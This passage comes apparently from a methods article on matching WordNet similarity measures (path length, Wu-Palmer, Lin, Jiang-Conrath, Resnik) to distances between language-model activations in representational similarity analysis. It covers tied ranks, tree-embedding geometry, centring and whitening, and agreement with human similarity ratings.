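| Leacock-Chodorow | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1/(1 + path length) | 1 | 0.93 |
| Wu-Palmer | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Lin | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Jiang-Conrath | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Resnik | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Subsumer depth | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Spearman's correlation ranges from 0.82 to 1 across measures for the same activations. Pearson's correlation also differs between path length and 1/(1 + path length), so a researcher who uses it with NLTK's path similarity isn't testing whether activation distance grows in proportion to the number of links.

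Path length is at the top only because the imaginary activations follow it, so the order of the rows has no general significance. If the activations followed Resnik's measure instead, it would have a correlation of 1 and path length would have 0.82.

Although Wu-Palmer has a correlation of 0.92 with path length, the two measures can correlate quite differently with the activations when the activations match neither closely. If the activations had a Spearman correlation of 0.30 with path length, their correlation with Wu-Palmer could in principle be anything from −0.09 to 0.65. This is because each list of ranks is a vector once its mean is subtracted, and the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The two measures are 23 degrees apart, and the activations are 73 degrees from path length, so the angle between the activations and Wu-Palmer must be between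 about 50 and 95 degrees. The activations would reach either limit only if they followed the specific ways in which the two measures differ, so the two correlations are probably much closer in practice.

### Ties and the choice of coefficient

WordNet distances contain many ties. Path length is always a whole number, and no path is longer than 32 links if the maximum depth is 16, the figure Yang and Yin use for WordNet. A list of 180 different synsets has 16,110 pairs, so on average about 500 pairs share each path length.

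Resnik's measure also produces many ties, because it depends only on the subsumer. Harispe and colleagues present Lin and Jiang-Conrath as refinements that fix this. In a tree, n words have at most n − 1 different subsumers, so 180 words give at most 179 different Resnik values, and the pairs are often spread very unevenly among them. If the list has 90 animals and 90 artifacts, the 8,100 pairs that combine an animal with an artifact all have the same subsumer, whole, so just over half of all pairs have the same value.

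Distances between activations are continuous numbers, so they almost never tie. This means no set of activations can match a heavily tied measure exactly, and correlation coefficients differ in how they handle the mismatch.

Spearman's coefficient normally gives tied pairs their average rank, so two pairs that would have had ranks 2 and 3 both get 2.5. *Degree-degree dependencies in directed networks with heavy-tailed degrees* (2013) points out that this leaves the sum of the ranks unchanged, but not the sum of their squares. The ranks become less spread out, and since Spearman's coefficient divides by that spread, ties make it larger than it would otherwise be.

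The alternative is to break the ties at random and take the average coefficient over all the ways of doing so. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) recommends this version, called rho-a, and traces it to a 1948 book by Kendall. Nobody has to draw random numbers to calculate it. If x and y are the two lists of average ranks for m word pairs, and x·y is the sum of their products, then

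rho-a = 12(x·y) / (m³ − m) − 3(m + 1) / (m − 1)

In effect, this divides by the spread that the ranks would have without ties.

Kendall's tau has corresponding versions, which differ in what they divide by. Tau-a takes the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements and divides it by the number of all comparisons, so a tie adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator. Tau-b divides the same difference by a smaller number, the geometric mean of the numbers of untied comparisons in the two lists. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma divides it by the number of comparisons that are untied in both lists.

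For example, a detailed WordNet measure might give six word pairs the distances 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, while a coarse measure gives them 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The activations might rank the pairs in the same order as the detailed measure, except with the last two swapped. The coarse measure has three ties, so it doesn't predict the order of the tied pairs. The detailed measure orders two of those three ties correctly.

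| Coefficient | Detailed measure | Coarse measure |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.943 | 0.956 |
| Tau-b | 0.867 | 0.894 |
| Gamma | 0.867 | 1 |
| Rho-a | 0.943 | 0.914 |
| Tau-a | 0.867 | 0.800 |

The ordinary Spearman coefficient, tau-b and gamma are higher for the coarse measure, even though the additional detail is right more often than not. Rho-a and tau-a are higher for the detailed measure.

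Nili and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with 92 items, where they generated the data from known distances. With tau-a, the matrix of true distances fitted the noisy data significantly better than every other candidate. With ordinary Spearman, two matrices that only sorted the items into categories fitted significantly better than the true one. They therefore recommend the tau-a version of Kendall's tau for tied matrices, and warn that Matlab's built-in function for Kendall's coefficient calculates tau-b. Tau-a is slow on large matrices, since 16,110 word pairs require about 130 million comparisons if the program makes them one by one. Rho-a is now the recommended measure in rsatoolbox, mainly because it is faster.

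Pohle and colleagues recommend gamma instead, because they want a coefficient that reaches 1 whenever the relationship is as strong as the ties allow. Tau-a can't do this, and tau-b doesn't always. Gamma makes sense for describing a single relationship, but a researcher choosing among WordNet measures needs a coefficient that doesn't give a measure a higher score for making fewer predictions. Resnik makes far fewer than Jiang-Conrath, and in the ten-pair example it has the higher gamma (0.93 against 0.80) but the lower tau-a (0.58 against 0.71).

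The same example shows that even the two recommended coefficients, rho-a and tau-a, can disagree. Wu-Palmer has a higher correlation than Jiang-Conrath under tau-a (0.78 to 0.71) but a lower one under rho-a (0.88 to 0.89). Under ordinary Spearman, Wu-Palmer is again higher (0.92 to 0.90). Differences of a few hundredths between measures with different numbers of ties are therefore hard to interpret.

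The disadvantage of tau-a and rho-a is that ties lower their maximum. For tau-a, the maximum is the share of comparisons that the WordNet measure doesn't tie. In the list of 90 animals and 90 artifacts, the one large group of tied pairs alone keeps Resnik's tau-a below 0.75 and its rho-a below 0.88, however good the activations are.

The limit is much lower for a matrix of zeros and ones, such as the one Papadimitriou and Prince built from parts of speech. Its tau-a can't be much above 0.5, and if only 5 percent of the word pairs belong to the same class, the maximum is just under 0.1. The ties in such a matrix are therefore a reason to expect low coefficients, in addition to the simplicity of the hypothesis.

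### How the word list changes the result

Removing car from the example leaves six pairs of animals. With the same imaginary activations, Spearman's correlation for Wu-Palmer rises from 0.92 to 1, because the reversal between path length and Wu-Palmer involved animal and car. Lin rises to 0.94, while Jiang-Conrath falls to 0.85 and Resnik to 0.66. Resnik gives all the remaining pairs the same value except dog and poodle.

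Wu-Palmer, Lin and Resnik give all four pairs that include car a similarity of 0. Because the scores don't vary, their correlation is undefined, and the software will return an error or a missing value. Jiang-Conrath still has a Spearman correlation of 0.95 on these pairs. Few researchers would choose such an extreme list, but as the number of distant pairs in a list grows, the correlations for Wu-Palmer, Lin and Resnik depend more on the few pairs whose shared ancestor is lower in the hierarchy.

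The same difficulty arises outside WordNet. *Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features in the ventral visual stream* compares two matrices of human judgements, one of how objects look and one of what they are. Both matrices contain many ties because many of their object pairs are completely dissimilar, so the study uses tau-a and obtains a coefficient of 0.01.

Even when the words come from a few tight categories, most pairs combine words from different categories and are therefore distant. With ten categories of 18 words each, only 1,530 of the 16,110 pairs, or 9.5 percent, are within a category. Kendall's tau compares these pairs two at a time, and only 0.9 percent of its comparisons involve two within-category pairs. A model could therefore represent the kinds of dog and the kinds of chair very well with little effect on the coefficient.

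The number of categories also affects the coefficient directly. Suppose that the activations and a WordNet measure without ties both rank every within-category pair as more similar than every between-category pair, but the activations otherwise order the pairs at random. If p is the share of pairs that are within a category, the expected Spearman correlation is 3p(1 − p). For two categories of 90 words each, p is about 0.5 and the correlation is 0.75. For ten categories of 18 words each, the correlation is 0.26. The activations separate within-category from between-category pairs perfectly in both cases, so coefficients from different word lists aren't comparable even if the studies use the same measure.

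The list with two categories would also make the choice of measure look unimportant. Any measure that separates the two groups and has no ties would have an expected correlation of 0.75, even if the measures disagreed completely about the order within each group. Agreement between measures on such a list is very weak evidence that they would agree on a list with more levels of the hierarchy.

Word lists from existing similarity tests can also mislead. Blanchard and colleagues compared depth with information content from the British National Corpus, both over all 146,690 noun concepts in their version of WordNet and over the words in three sets of human similarity ratings. Using the corpus made more difference over all of WordNet than in any of the three samples, which they considered unrepresentative. A researcher who tested the measures on those words could therefore underestimate how much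 a corpus-based measure would change the results elsewhere.

Even a random sample of words can favour one measure by chance. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* reports simulations of brain-imaging studies in which two candidate matrices fitted equally well over 1,000 items, but each simulated study used only a sample of the items. Tests that ignored this sampling falsely indicated that one candidate was better in as many as 60 percent of the studies with 40 subjects. Two WordNet measures that fit a model equally well over the whole vocabulary could likewise differ in fit on a sample of 180 words.

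## Which measure fits which distance between activations?

A researcher who runs RSA on a taxonomy chooses one formula for distances in WordNet and another for distances between activations. These choices depend on each other, because a model that stores a taxonomy in a particular way will have cosine distances that match one WordNet measure and Euclidean distances that match another. The wrong pairing lowers the correlation even if the model has stored the taxonomy perfectly.

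### A taxonomy built from perpendicular directions

*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple way to place a tree in space. The root goes at the origin. Each link gets its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and each concept lies one unit from its hypernym in the direction of the link between them. A concept's vector is therefore the sum of the unit vectors along the links above it, so the set of links that described a concept earlier now gives its position in space.

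The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching coordinates and adds up the results. Here each coordinate is 1 if the link is above the concept and 0 if it is not, so the dot product counts the links that two concepts share. That number is the depth of their lowest common subsumer, s. The dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length, which is the concept's own depth. Three results follow:

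x · y = d(s)

‖x − y‖² = d(x) + d(y) − 2d(s) = path(x, y)

cos(x, y) = d(s) / √(d(x)d(y))

For robin and dog, the dot product is 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 4 and the cosine is 1/3.

Coenen and colleagues wanted the second result for syntax trees rather than WordNet. Hewitt and Manning had found that their probe worked with squared distances and asked why. The reason is that unsquared distances can't reproduce a tree that branches. If a root has three children, any two of them are 2 links apart and each is 1 link from the root, so the root must be halfway between any two children on a straight line. The second and third children must then both be directly opposite the first, which puts them in the same place, although they should be 2 apart.

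With this embedding, unsquared Euclidean distance equals the square root of path length. The pairs stay in the same order, so Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients don't change. Pearson's falls slightly, to 0.99 for the ten pairs in the example.

The cosine formula is nearly the same as Wu-Palmer. Both divide the depth of the subsumer by an average of the two concepts' depths, but Wu-Palmer uses the arithmetic mean and cosine the geometric mean. For depths of 7 and 9, the means are 8 and 7.94, so the two similarities differ by less than 1 percent. For depths of 4 and 12, the means are 8 and 6.93, so the cosine is 15 percent higher. As with Lin's measure, changing the mean can reorder pairs, but cosine and Wu-Palmer rank the ten example pairs identically.

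The links don't have to be equally long. If the squared length of each link is the gain in information content along it, the same algebra gives the corpus-based measures:

| Comparison of activations | Every link has length 1 | Squared length is the gain in information content |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distance | Path length | Jiang-Conrath |
| Dot product | Subsumer depth | Resnik |
| Cosine | Close to Wu-Palmer | Close to Lin |

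Researchers should choose the column by how long each link is in the model and the row by how they compare the activations. Cosine distance and path length belong to different rows, although they are a natural combination because both are standard options in software.

Real link lengths may match neither column. Coenen and colleagues measured the lengths of grammatical links in BERT large after applying Hewitt and Manning's probe. The probe had been trained to make every link the same length, but the average squared length still ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation.

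An exact embedding of all of WordNet needs one dimension per link, which is far more than a language model's activations have. A word list needs far fewer, because a chain of links with no branches and no listed words along it can share one direction. A list of 180 words needs at most 359 directions. These directions also don't have to be exactly perpendicular. Coenen and colleagues show that random ones work approximately, since two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. With 2,048 dimensions, the squared distance between two concepts would typically be within about 3 percent of their path length. A model could therefore come close to this geometry without any mechanism for keeping the links' directions separate, as long as each concept inherits the vector of its hypernym.

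### Evidence for perpendicular components

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect part of this structure in a real model. In the paper, adding a vector that represents animal to the model's final activation should make the next word more likely to be an animal. It should not change how likely a mammal is relative to a bird, because a vector that did so would represent a mixture of animal and something more specific.

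From this requirement they prove that the vector for animal is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for mammal and animal. The same holds at each further step down, so the vector for dog can be written as

dog = animal + (mammal − animal) + (dog − mammal)

where the three parts are perpendicular to one another. This is the tree embedding along a single chain.

They tested the prediction on the output embedding of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers. They took the 593 noun synsets with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary, counting words for anything below the synset. For each synset, they fitted a vector that gave those words nearly the same projection and separated them from the rest of the vocabulary. The vectors generalised to words left out of the fit. When they fitted each vector on 70 percent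 of its words, the remaining words had projections close to the predicted value of 1, and random words had projections close to 0. The cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0 across the hierarchy. Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

Near-perpendicular vectors are weak evidence by themselves, because almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, concludes that the result is trivially true in such spaces and appears even where it should not. Park and colleagues report two controls. When they replaced the parent with a randomly chosen concept, the cosine was far from 0, because the difference then also contains that concept's negated vector. When they shuffled the embeddings to remove their meaning, the cosine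 was still close to 0 at first, simply because the words under a child are a subset of those under its parent. But when they fitted each vector on a separate random 70 percent of its words, the shuffled cosines moved to about −0.2 while the real ones stayed near 0.

The critique matters less for the choice of measure than for claims about how the model works. The formulas for distance and cosine hold whether the directions are perpendicular for an interesting reason or by default, but they require related concepts to share components. The comparison with shuffled embeddings supports this assumption, since sibling concepts had clearly similar vectors in the real model and nearly perpendicular ones after shuffling.

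Even so, the theorem doesn't give the whole tree embedding. It doesn't determine the lengths of the components, so it gives no basis for choosing between path length and Jiang-Conrath, or between Wu-Palmer and Lin. It also doesn't show that the components of siblings, such as mammal − animal and bird − animal, are perpendicular. If a concept had only two children and its vector were their average, the children's components would point in opposite directions. The squared distance between the siblings would then be four times that between parent and child, instead of twice.

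Park and colleagues also show the cosines between their concept vectors next to the path similarity, 1/(1 + path), and the two patterns look alike. But they report no correlation, and their geometry suggests a different measure. If the components along a chain are perpendicular, the cosine between a parent and its child is the parent vector's length divided by the child's. If the links are also equal in length, this cosine is 0.71 for depths 1 and 2 and 0.95 for depths 9 and 10. Wu-Palmer similarity is close to these values, at 0.67 and 0.95, while path similarity is 0.5 in both cases.

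### A geometry that follows path length

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, reach a different geometry by starting from the text on which models learn. Their assumption is that words occur near each other more often if they are close in WordNet. For two words i and j, they compare the probability P(i, j) of finding them near each other with the probability P(i)P(j) expected if the words were independent:

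M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)))

M is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, positive for words that occur together more often, and always between −2 and 2.

They calculated M from English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 positions apart and giving nearer ones more weight. The nouns had to be single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary and have one clearly preferred sense, which left 11,735. To turn WordNet into a tree, they kept only the hypernym that gave each synset the greatest depth. They then removed synsets without an eligible word, so if dog and mammal were both eligible but nothing between them was, the two would be one link apart. Path lengths in this tree are therefore shorter than those from standard WordNet software.

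The average of M fell roughly exponentially with path length L in this reduced hierarchy, over distances from 0 to 6 links. The fitted curve is

f(L) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235L)

so each additional link leaves about 29 percent of the previous value. The average also fell with path length in the original WordNet graph.

The connection to activations runs through word2vec, an older method that learns a single vector for each word from its neighbours in text. Earlier work had shown that a close variant of word2vec makes the dot product of two words' vectors approximate M. If the approximation were exact, and M depended only on path length, then

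x · y = f(L)

The consequences for distances follow in two steps. A word is 0 links from itself, so every vector has the same squared length, f(0). Dividing the dot product by this gives

cos(x, y) = f(L) / f(0) = e^(−1.235L)

‖x − y‖² = 2f(0) − 2f(L)

Cosine and Euclidean distance both rank the pairs exactly as path length does, so their Spearman correlation with path length would be 1. Their Pearson correlation would be lower, because the curve of distance against path length is steep for the first link or two and then almost flat. For the ten pairs in the example, Pearson's correlation would be 0.75 with path length, 0.86 with Leacock-Chodorow and 0.94 with 1/(1 + path). The last two are transformations of path length that make no difference to a rank correlation, but they raise Pearson's because they bend in the same direction as the curve.

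The flat part of the curve is a problem for rank correlations too. The predicted cosine is 0.29 for one link, 0.085 for two, 0.025 for three and 0.007 for four. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so beyond three links the predicted differences are smaller than chance variation. Most pairs in a typical word list are more than three links apart, so their order would be mostly noise, and a model could match this account well and still have a modest Spearman correlation with path length.

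Nava and Wyart tested the geometry by examining its main directions of variation. They sampled 15-concept trees from WordNet, with three levels below the top concept and two children for each concept above the bottom level. The theory predicts that all the concepts have the same sign along the direction with the most variation, that the second direction separates the two main branches, and that later ones make finer divisions. In a tree of organisms, for example, the second direction should separate plants from animals, and the next two should separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

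They compared the leading directions predicted by the fitted curve with those in two sets of vectors, word2vec-style vectors calculated from M and Gemma 2B's output embedding. They used up to 5,000 trees for each of the 21 concepts with enough descendants. Both sets of vectors agreed with the prediction far better than the same vectors with shuffled labels. The agreement also held when the baseline shuffled vectors only within each tree, and when they replaced the exponential with a power law. In activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the agreement was much weaker but still above the baselines.

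These results show that the vectors are organised by branch, from coarse to fine, but not that path length fits better than another measure. The tree embedding has the same kind of leading directions because its dot products, like those of Nava and Wyart, don't change if two matching branches swap places. Their proof of the branching pattern relies mainly on that symmetry. The power law also succeeds, which shows that the test isn't very sensitive to the exact formula.

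### Where the two geometries disagree

The accounts differ on cosine, which should correlate best with Wu-Palmer if the links are equal and perpendicular, but with path length if co-occurrence determines the dot products. None of these papers compares WordNet measures, so this contrast is inferred from their formulas.

The predictions differ for pairs with the same path length but different depths. In WordNet, canine and feline are two links apart, and so are living thing and artifact. If dot products depend only on path length, the two pairs should have the same cosine. In the tree embedding, canine and feline share 11 of the 12 links above each of them, so their cosine is 0.92, while living thing and artifact share 3 of 4, so theirs is 0.75.

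Nava and Wyart report the opposite comparison and find that when the depth of the subsumer is constant, M still falls as path length increases. At least for co-occurrence in text, this is good evidence against a measure that uses only the subsumer, such as Resnik's. It isn't evidence against Wu-Palmer, which also falls as the path below a fixed subsumer gets longer.

Even when the components are perpendicular, cosine can follow either measure, depending on how quickly the components grow with depth. It follows Wu-Palmer if each link adds the same amount to a vector's squared length, and path length if each link multiplies the squared length by the same factor. For an example of the second case, suppose that the root's vector has length 1 and that squared length quadruples with each link below it. Animal then has a squared length of 4, and robin, dog and car have 64. Robin and dog share the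 part that belongs to animal, so their cosine is 4/64, or 1/16. Animal and car share only the root's part, so their cosine is 1/√(4 × 64), which is also 1/16. Both pairs are four links apart, and in general the cosine halves with every link on the path.

This also helps to explain how Nava and Wyart could reproduce the result of Park's group. They built word vectors from the fitted curve alone, estimated concept vectors the same way Park's group had, and again found that parents were nearly perpendicular to the difference between child and parent. They conclude that the pattern need not come from a mechanism for representing hierarchies in the language model. The curve gives every word a vector of the same length, but a concept vector combines many words. The average of all the animal words is much shorter than the vector for *poodle*, because most animal words have little in common with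 one another in the fitted model. Averaging makes the vectors for general concepts shorter than those for specific ones, which the perpendicular structure requires.

The choice of measure therefore depends on what the rows of the dissimilarity matrix stand for. If animal is represented by the model's vector for the word *animal*, as in most RSA studies, the co-occurrence account applies more directly, and path length is the natural first choice. If it is represented by a vector estimated from all the words for animals, the results of Park and colleagues apply, and the case for Wu-Palmer or Lin is stronger.

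The choice is easier for Euclidean distance, because both geometries then rank the pairs by path length if the links in the tree embedding are equally long. However, unlike cosine, Euclidean distance responds to any difference in length between two vectors, including differences unrelated to the taxonomy.

### Centring

Centring subtracts the average vector from every activation. This shifts all the points by the same amount, so the Euclidean distances between them stay the same. Cosine distances can change, because they depend on angles measured from the origin.

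One reason to centre is that a model's vectors often have a large component in common. Nava and Wyart centred Gemma's vectors partly to remove it. In the tree embedding, such a component acts like an extra link that lies above every word. If its squared length is c, the cosine becomes

cos(x, y) = (c + d(s)) / √((c + d(x))(c + d(y)))

With c = 0, this is the earlier formula, which resembles Wu-Palmer. As c grows, the cosine distance 1 − cos(x, y) approaches path(x, y)/(2c), which is proportional to path length. Uncentred activations could therefore favour path length even in a model with equal, perpendicular links, and that result would be due to the common component, not the taxonomy.

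Centring on the wrong average creates a different problem. The table gives Spearman correlations for the ten example pairs, assuming the activations follow the tree embedding exactly. The common component has a squared length of 10.

| Distance between activations | Path length | Wu-Palmer |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, centred or not | 1 | 0.92 |
| Cosine | 0.92 | 1 |
| Cosine, with a common component | 0.997 | 0.94 |
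| Cosine, centred on the five words | 0.77 | 0.59 |

In the last row, centring removes any common component but also distorts the taxonomy. Animal now has a higher cosine with car (−0.15) than with dog (−0.26), because the five words are a lopsided sample. If a share p of the words lies below a link, centring changes the coordinate for that link from 1 to 1 − p for those words, and from 0 to −p for all the others. These changes are small if the link is above only a few words, but if it is above most of the list, the coordinate moves towards 0 for the words below it and towards −1 for the others.

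The distortion should be small if the average comes from a large and varied vocabulary. Park and colleagues centre on the average of all of Gemma's tokens because a random word then has a projection near 0 on most directions, as their theory requires. In the co-occurrence account, centring on the whole vocabulary should change very little, because most pairs of words have a dot product close to 0, which makes their average vector short.

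Sometimes a researcher does want to centre on the word list. If every word is an animal, centring completely removes the six links from entity to animal, since all the words share them. Wu-Palmer still includes those links, so the researcher should recalculate it with animal as the root. For dog and cat, this lowers the similarity from 0.85 to 0.71. Path length doesn't need this correction, because the path between two words never includes links that the whole list shares.

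### Whitening

Whitening goes further than centring. It rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, and it also removes correlations between dimensions. If v is a vector, μ the average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together, the whitened vector is

g = Σ^(−1/2)(v − μ)

Whitening changes both Euclidean distances and cosines, because it shrinks directions with a lot of variation and expands those with little. If the directions with the most variation separate the broadest categories, as they do in Nava and Wyart's trees, whitening reduces the weight of broad divisions, such as plant versus animal, relative to finer ones.

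Park and colleagues whiten for a theoretical reason. A model's predictions depend on dot products between its final activation and its output embedding, so you can stretch one space and compress the other without changing any prediction. This makes ordinary angles in the output embedding partly arbitrary. In earlier work, they argued for the version of the space in which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and the sex of the person it refers to, are perpendicular. They use whitening to estimate that version.

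Their perpendicular components depend on whitening. When they centred Gemma's output embedding without whitening it, the cosine between the parent and the difference was no longer close to 0. The branching pattern in Nava and Wyart is more robust, since it appeared in Gemma's output embedding with or without whitening. A researcher who uses cosine on centred but unwhitened embeddings therefore has evidence of a hierarchy from coarse to fine, but can't use the argument from perpendicular components to Wu-Palmer.

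Whitening can erase the differences between distances that RSA relies on if the covariance is estimated only from the words being compared, because there are usually fewer words than dimensions. A researcher with 180 words and 2,048 dimensions, for example, might estimate the covariance from those 180 activations. Once centred, 180 points span at most 179 dimensions, and they can vary equally in all 179 only if every point is equally far from every other. Whitening therefore gives all 16,110 pairs the same distance, so the distances no longer reflect anything the model encoded. Regularising the covariance estimate weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Both groups avoided the problem by estimating the covariance from Gemma's whole vocabulary.

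That solution is available only for the embeddings, which have one fixed vector for each token. In the layers between them, a researcher would need activations for many thousands of other words and would have to choose contexts to present them in. The theoretical argument also doesn't extend to those layers, whose geometry Park and colleagues leave as an open question. Nava and Wyart centred middle-layer activations on the average of their WordNet vocabulary and did not whiten them.

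## Which measure agrees best with human judgements of similarity?

Researchers usually choose a WordNet measure for its agreement with human judgements, and the geometry of activations is a fairly new reason for choosing one. To test agreement, they ask volunteers to rate how similar the words in each pair are, calculate the similarity of the same pairs in WordNet, and prefer the measure whose scores correlate best with the ratings. Resnik explains that similarity, like plausibility or typicality, is a matter of human perception and intuition, so a similarity measure is only as good as its predictions of human behaviour.

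### Resnik's 28 noun pairs

In 1965 Rubenstein and Goodenough asked 51 students to rate 65 pairs of nouns for similarity of meaning, on a scale from 0 to 4. In 1991 Miller and Charles took 30 of these pairs, ten each from the top, middle and bottom of the scale, and collected new ratings from 38 students. Many later comparisons use one of these two lists.

Resnik compared WordNet scores with Miller and Charles's average ratings for 28 of the 30 pairs, because his version of WordNet lacked one of the nouns. Pearson's correlation was 0.79 for his own measure and 0.66 for path length. He also asked ten computer scientists to rate the pairs. On average, one person's ratings correlated at 0.90 with Miller and Charles's averages, and he treated this as the highest correlation a measure could be expected to reach. Yang and Yin argue that this limit is too low, because a measure has to predict a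 group's average rather than one person's ratings. For these nouns, the averages of two separate groups correlate at 0.96 or 0.97.

Information content's advantage over path length, 0.79 to 0.66, depends on how Resnik scored five of the pairs. WordNet then had several noun hierarchies with no common root, and he gave any pair from different hierarchies a similarity of 0. This is reasonable for information content, since an artificial root would have an information content of 0. For path length, however, he calculated similarity by subtracting the number of links from 30. The other 23 pairs score between 18 and 30, so the five zeros are extreme outliers, and Pearson's correlation is sensitive to outliers.

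Resnik's article lists the score of every pair, so anyone can check how much this matters. If the five pairs get 17 instead of 0, just below the lowest score among the others, the correlation for path length rises from 0.66 to 0.79, the same as for Resnik's information-content measure. Spearman's correlation is 0.82 for path length and 0.79 for Resnik's measure, whether the five pairs get 0 or 17. Spearman's is the kind of coefficient that most suits RSA, and with it the best-known evidence against path length disappears.

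The list also has an unusual number of very close pairs. In ten of the 28, such as *car* and *automobile* or *boy* and *lad*, the two words share a synset or are one link apart, and people rated nearly all of these pairs above 3. Without them, Spearman's correlation with the human ratings falls to 0.50 for path length and 0.53 for Resnik's measure, so the high correlations on the full list come largely from separating near-synonyms from other pairs. That distinction matters little in RSA, because a word list contains no synonyms if each word has its own synset, and few of its pairs are one link apart.

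### Five measures on two tasks

Budanitsky and Hirst compared five measures on both lists, with an artificial root that gave every pair a path. One of the five, by Hirst and St-Onge, also follows links other than "is a kind of", such as the link from a car to its parts. Their Pearson correlations with the average ratings were:

| Measure | 30 pairs | 65 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang-Conrath | 0.85 | 0.78 |
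| Lin | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Leacock-Chodorow | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Resnik | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Hirst–St-Onge | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Jiang-Conrath ranks first on the short list and fourth on the long one, although the long list includes nearly all the pairs on the short list. None of the differences in either column is statistically significant. Budanitsky and Hirst concluded that the available ratings were far too few and turned to a practical task.

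The task was to find misspellings that happen to be real words, such as *diary* for *dairy*. They took about 500 articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and replaced one word in every 200 with a noun of similar spelling. In one article, *case* became *cage*. This gave them 1,408 errors among 107,233 words. Their program marked a word as suspect if no sense of it was related to any nearby word. It then raised an alarm if a similarly spelled word was related to the context. They set each measure's threshold for relatedness at the point that separated the near-synonyms among the 65 pairs from the rest.

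When the program searched only the paragraph around each word, Jiang-Conrath found half of the errors, and 18 percent of its alarms were correct, compared with 1.3 percent for guessing. The F-measure, which combines the two figures into one score, was 0.25 for Jiang-Conrath, 0.20 for Lin, 0.18 for Leacock-Chodorow, 0.15 for Resnik and 0.15 for Hirst–St-Onge. Jiang-Conrath's lead was statistically significant, but the difference between Lin and Leacock-Chodorow was not. Budanitsky and Hirst cite several other applications, such as working out which sense of a word a sentence uses, in which Jiang-Conrath also did best or nearly best, and one in which the choice of measure made little difference.

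This is the strongest evidence for any single measure, but it doesn't carry over easily to RSA. The program uses only a yes or no for each pair, so the order of the pairs within each side of the threshold doesn't affect its results. RSA depends on that order, and most of the pairs would be on the "unrelated" side.

Word frequency may also have helped Jiang-Conrath. The words in a newspaper are mostly common, but the program that inserted the errors could pick any noun with the right spelling, so the errors were probably rarer on average than the words they replaced. Jiang-Conrath puts rare words far from nearly everything, which would make them easier to flag as errors whatever their place in the taxonomy. A few senses also account for most uses of a word, and Yang and Yin argue that measures which use corpus frequencies can benefit from this in applications like this one, while link counting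 can't. They therefore prefer direct comparison with human ratings.

### Seven sets of ratings

Yang and Yin compared eight taxonomic measures on seven sets of ratings (three of nouns, three of verbs and one mixed). They used the six measures discussed so far, Hirst–St-Onge, and an earlier measure by Yang and Powers that multiplies similarity by a constant factor for each link. The two largest sets of a single word class were 666 noun pairs from SimLex-999 and 3,000 verb pairs from SimVerb-3500. Raters for both collections were told to judge similarity and disregard mere association, such as that between *coffee* and *cup*. The published scores run from 0 to 10.

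The first two columns of numbers give Spearman's correlation with the ratings in these sets. The last three divide the noun pairs by how similar people found them. The table omits Leacock-Chodorow because it should order pairs exactly as path length does.

| Measure | All nouns | All verbs | Nouns rated 0–3 | Nouns rated 3–6 | Nouns rated 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
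| Wu-Palmer | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Lin | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Jiang-Conrath | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Resnik | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Yang and Powers | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Hirst–St-Onge | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Path length, Wu-Palmer, Lin and Jiang-Conrath score within 0.01 of one another on both nouns and verbs. Yang and Yin conclude that path length is the main factor in predicting similarity and that corrections for depth or frequency add little.

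They compared the measures across all seven sets with a Friedman test, which ranks the measures within each set of ratings and checks whether some tend to rank higher than others. They found no significant difference between link counting and information content (p = 0.37). Their test statistic of 7.65 implies that the rankings from two sets have a correlation of only about 0.02 on average. The measures that did best on one set of ratings are therefore almost no guide to which will do best on another.

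That is a good argument against a single best measure, but it doesn't show that the measures are interchangeable, because different measures could do better on different sets. The averages show some sign of this. Jiang-Conrath and Lin did about equally well on nouns and verbs, while the average correlations of the other six measures were between 24 and 48 percent higher on nouns than on verbs.

Seven sets are also too few to distinguish between two particular measures. With only two measures, the Friedman test amounts to counting which one wins more often. Winning on six of the seven sets gives an exact p-value of 0.125, so a measure has to win on all seven to reach significance. A measure that was better on 80 percent of all possible sets would do that only about one time in five. There are also fewer than seven independent sets, because the mixed set is SimLex-999, which also supplied one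 of the noun sets and one of the verb sets. Finally, the test gives a set of 65 pairs the same weight as one of 3,000.

On a large set of 666 noun pairs, Resnik's measure has a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, and path length has a correlation of 0.58. Yang and Yin's taxonomic measures have an average correlation of 0.80 with one another on these pairs. If Resnik's measure and path length are also correlated at 0.80, a standard test for comparing correlations with the same ratings gives a p-value below 0.001, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

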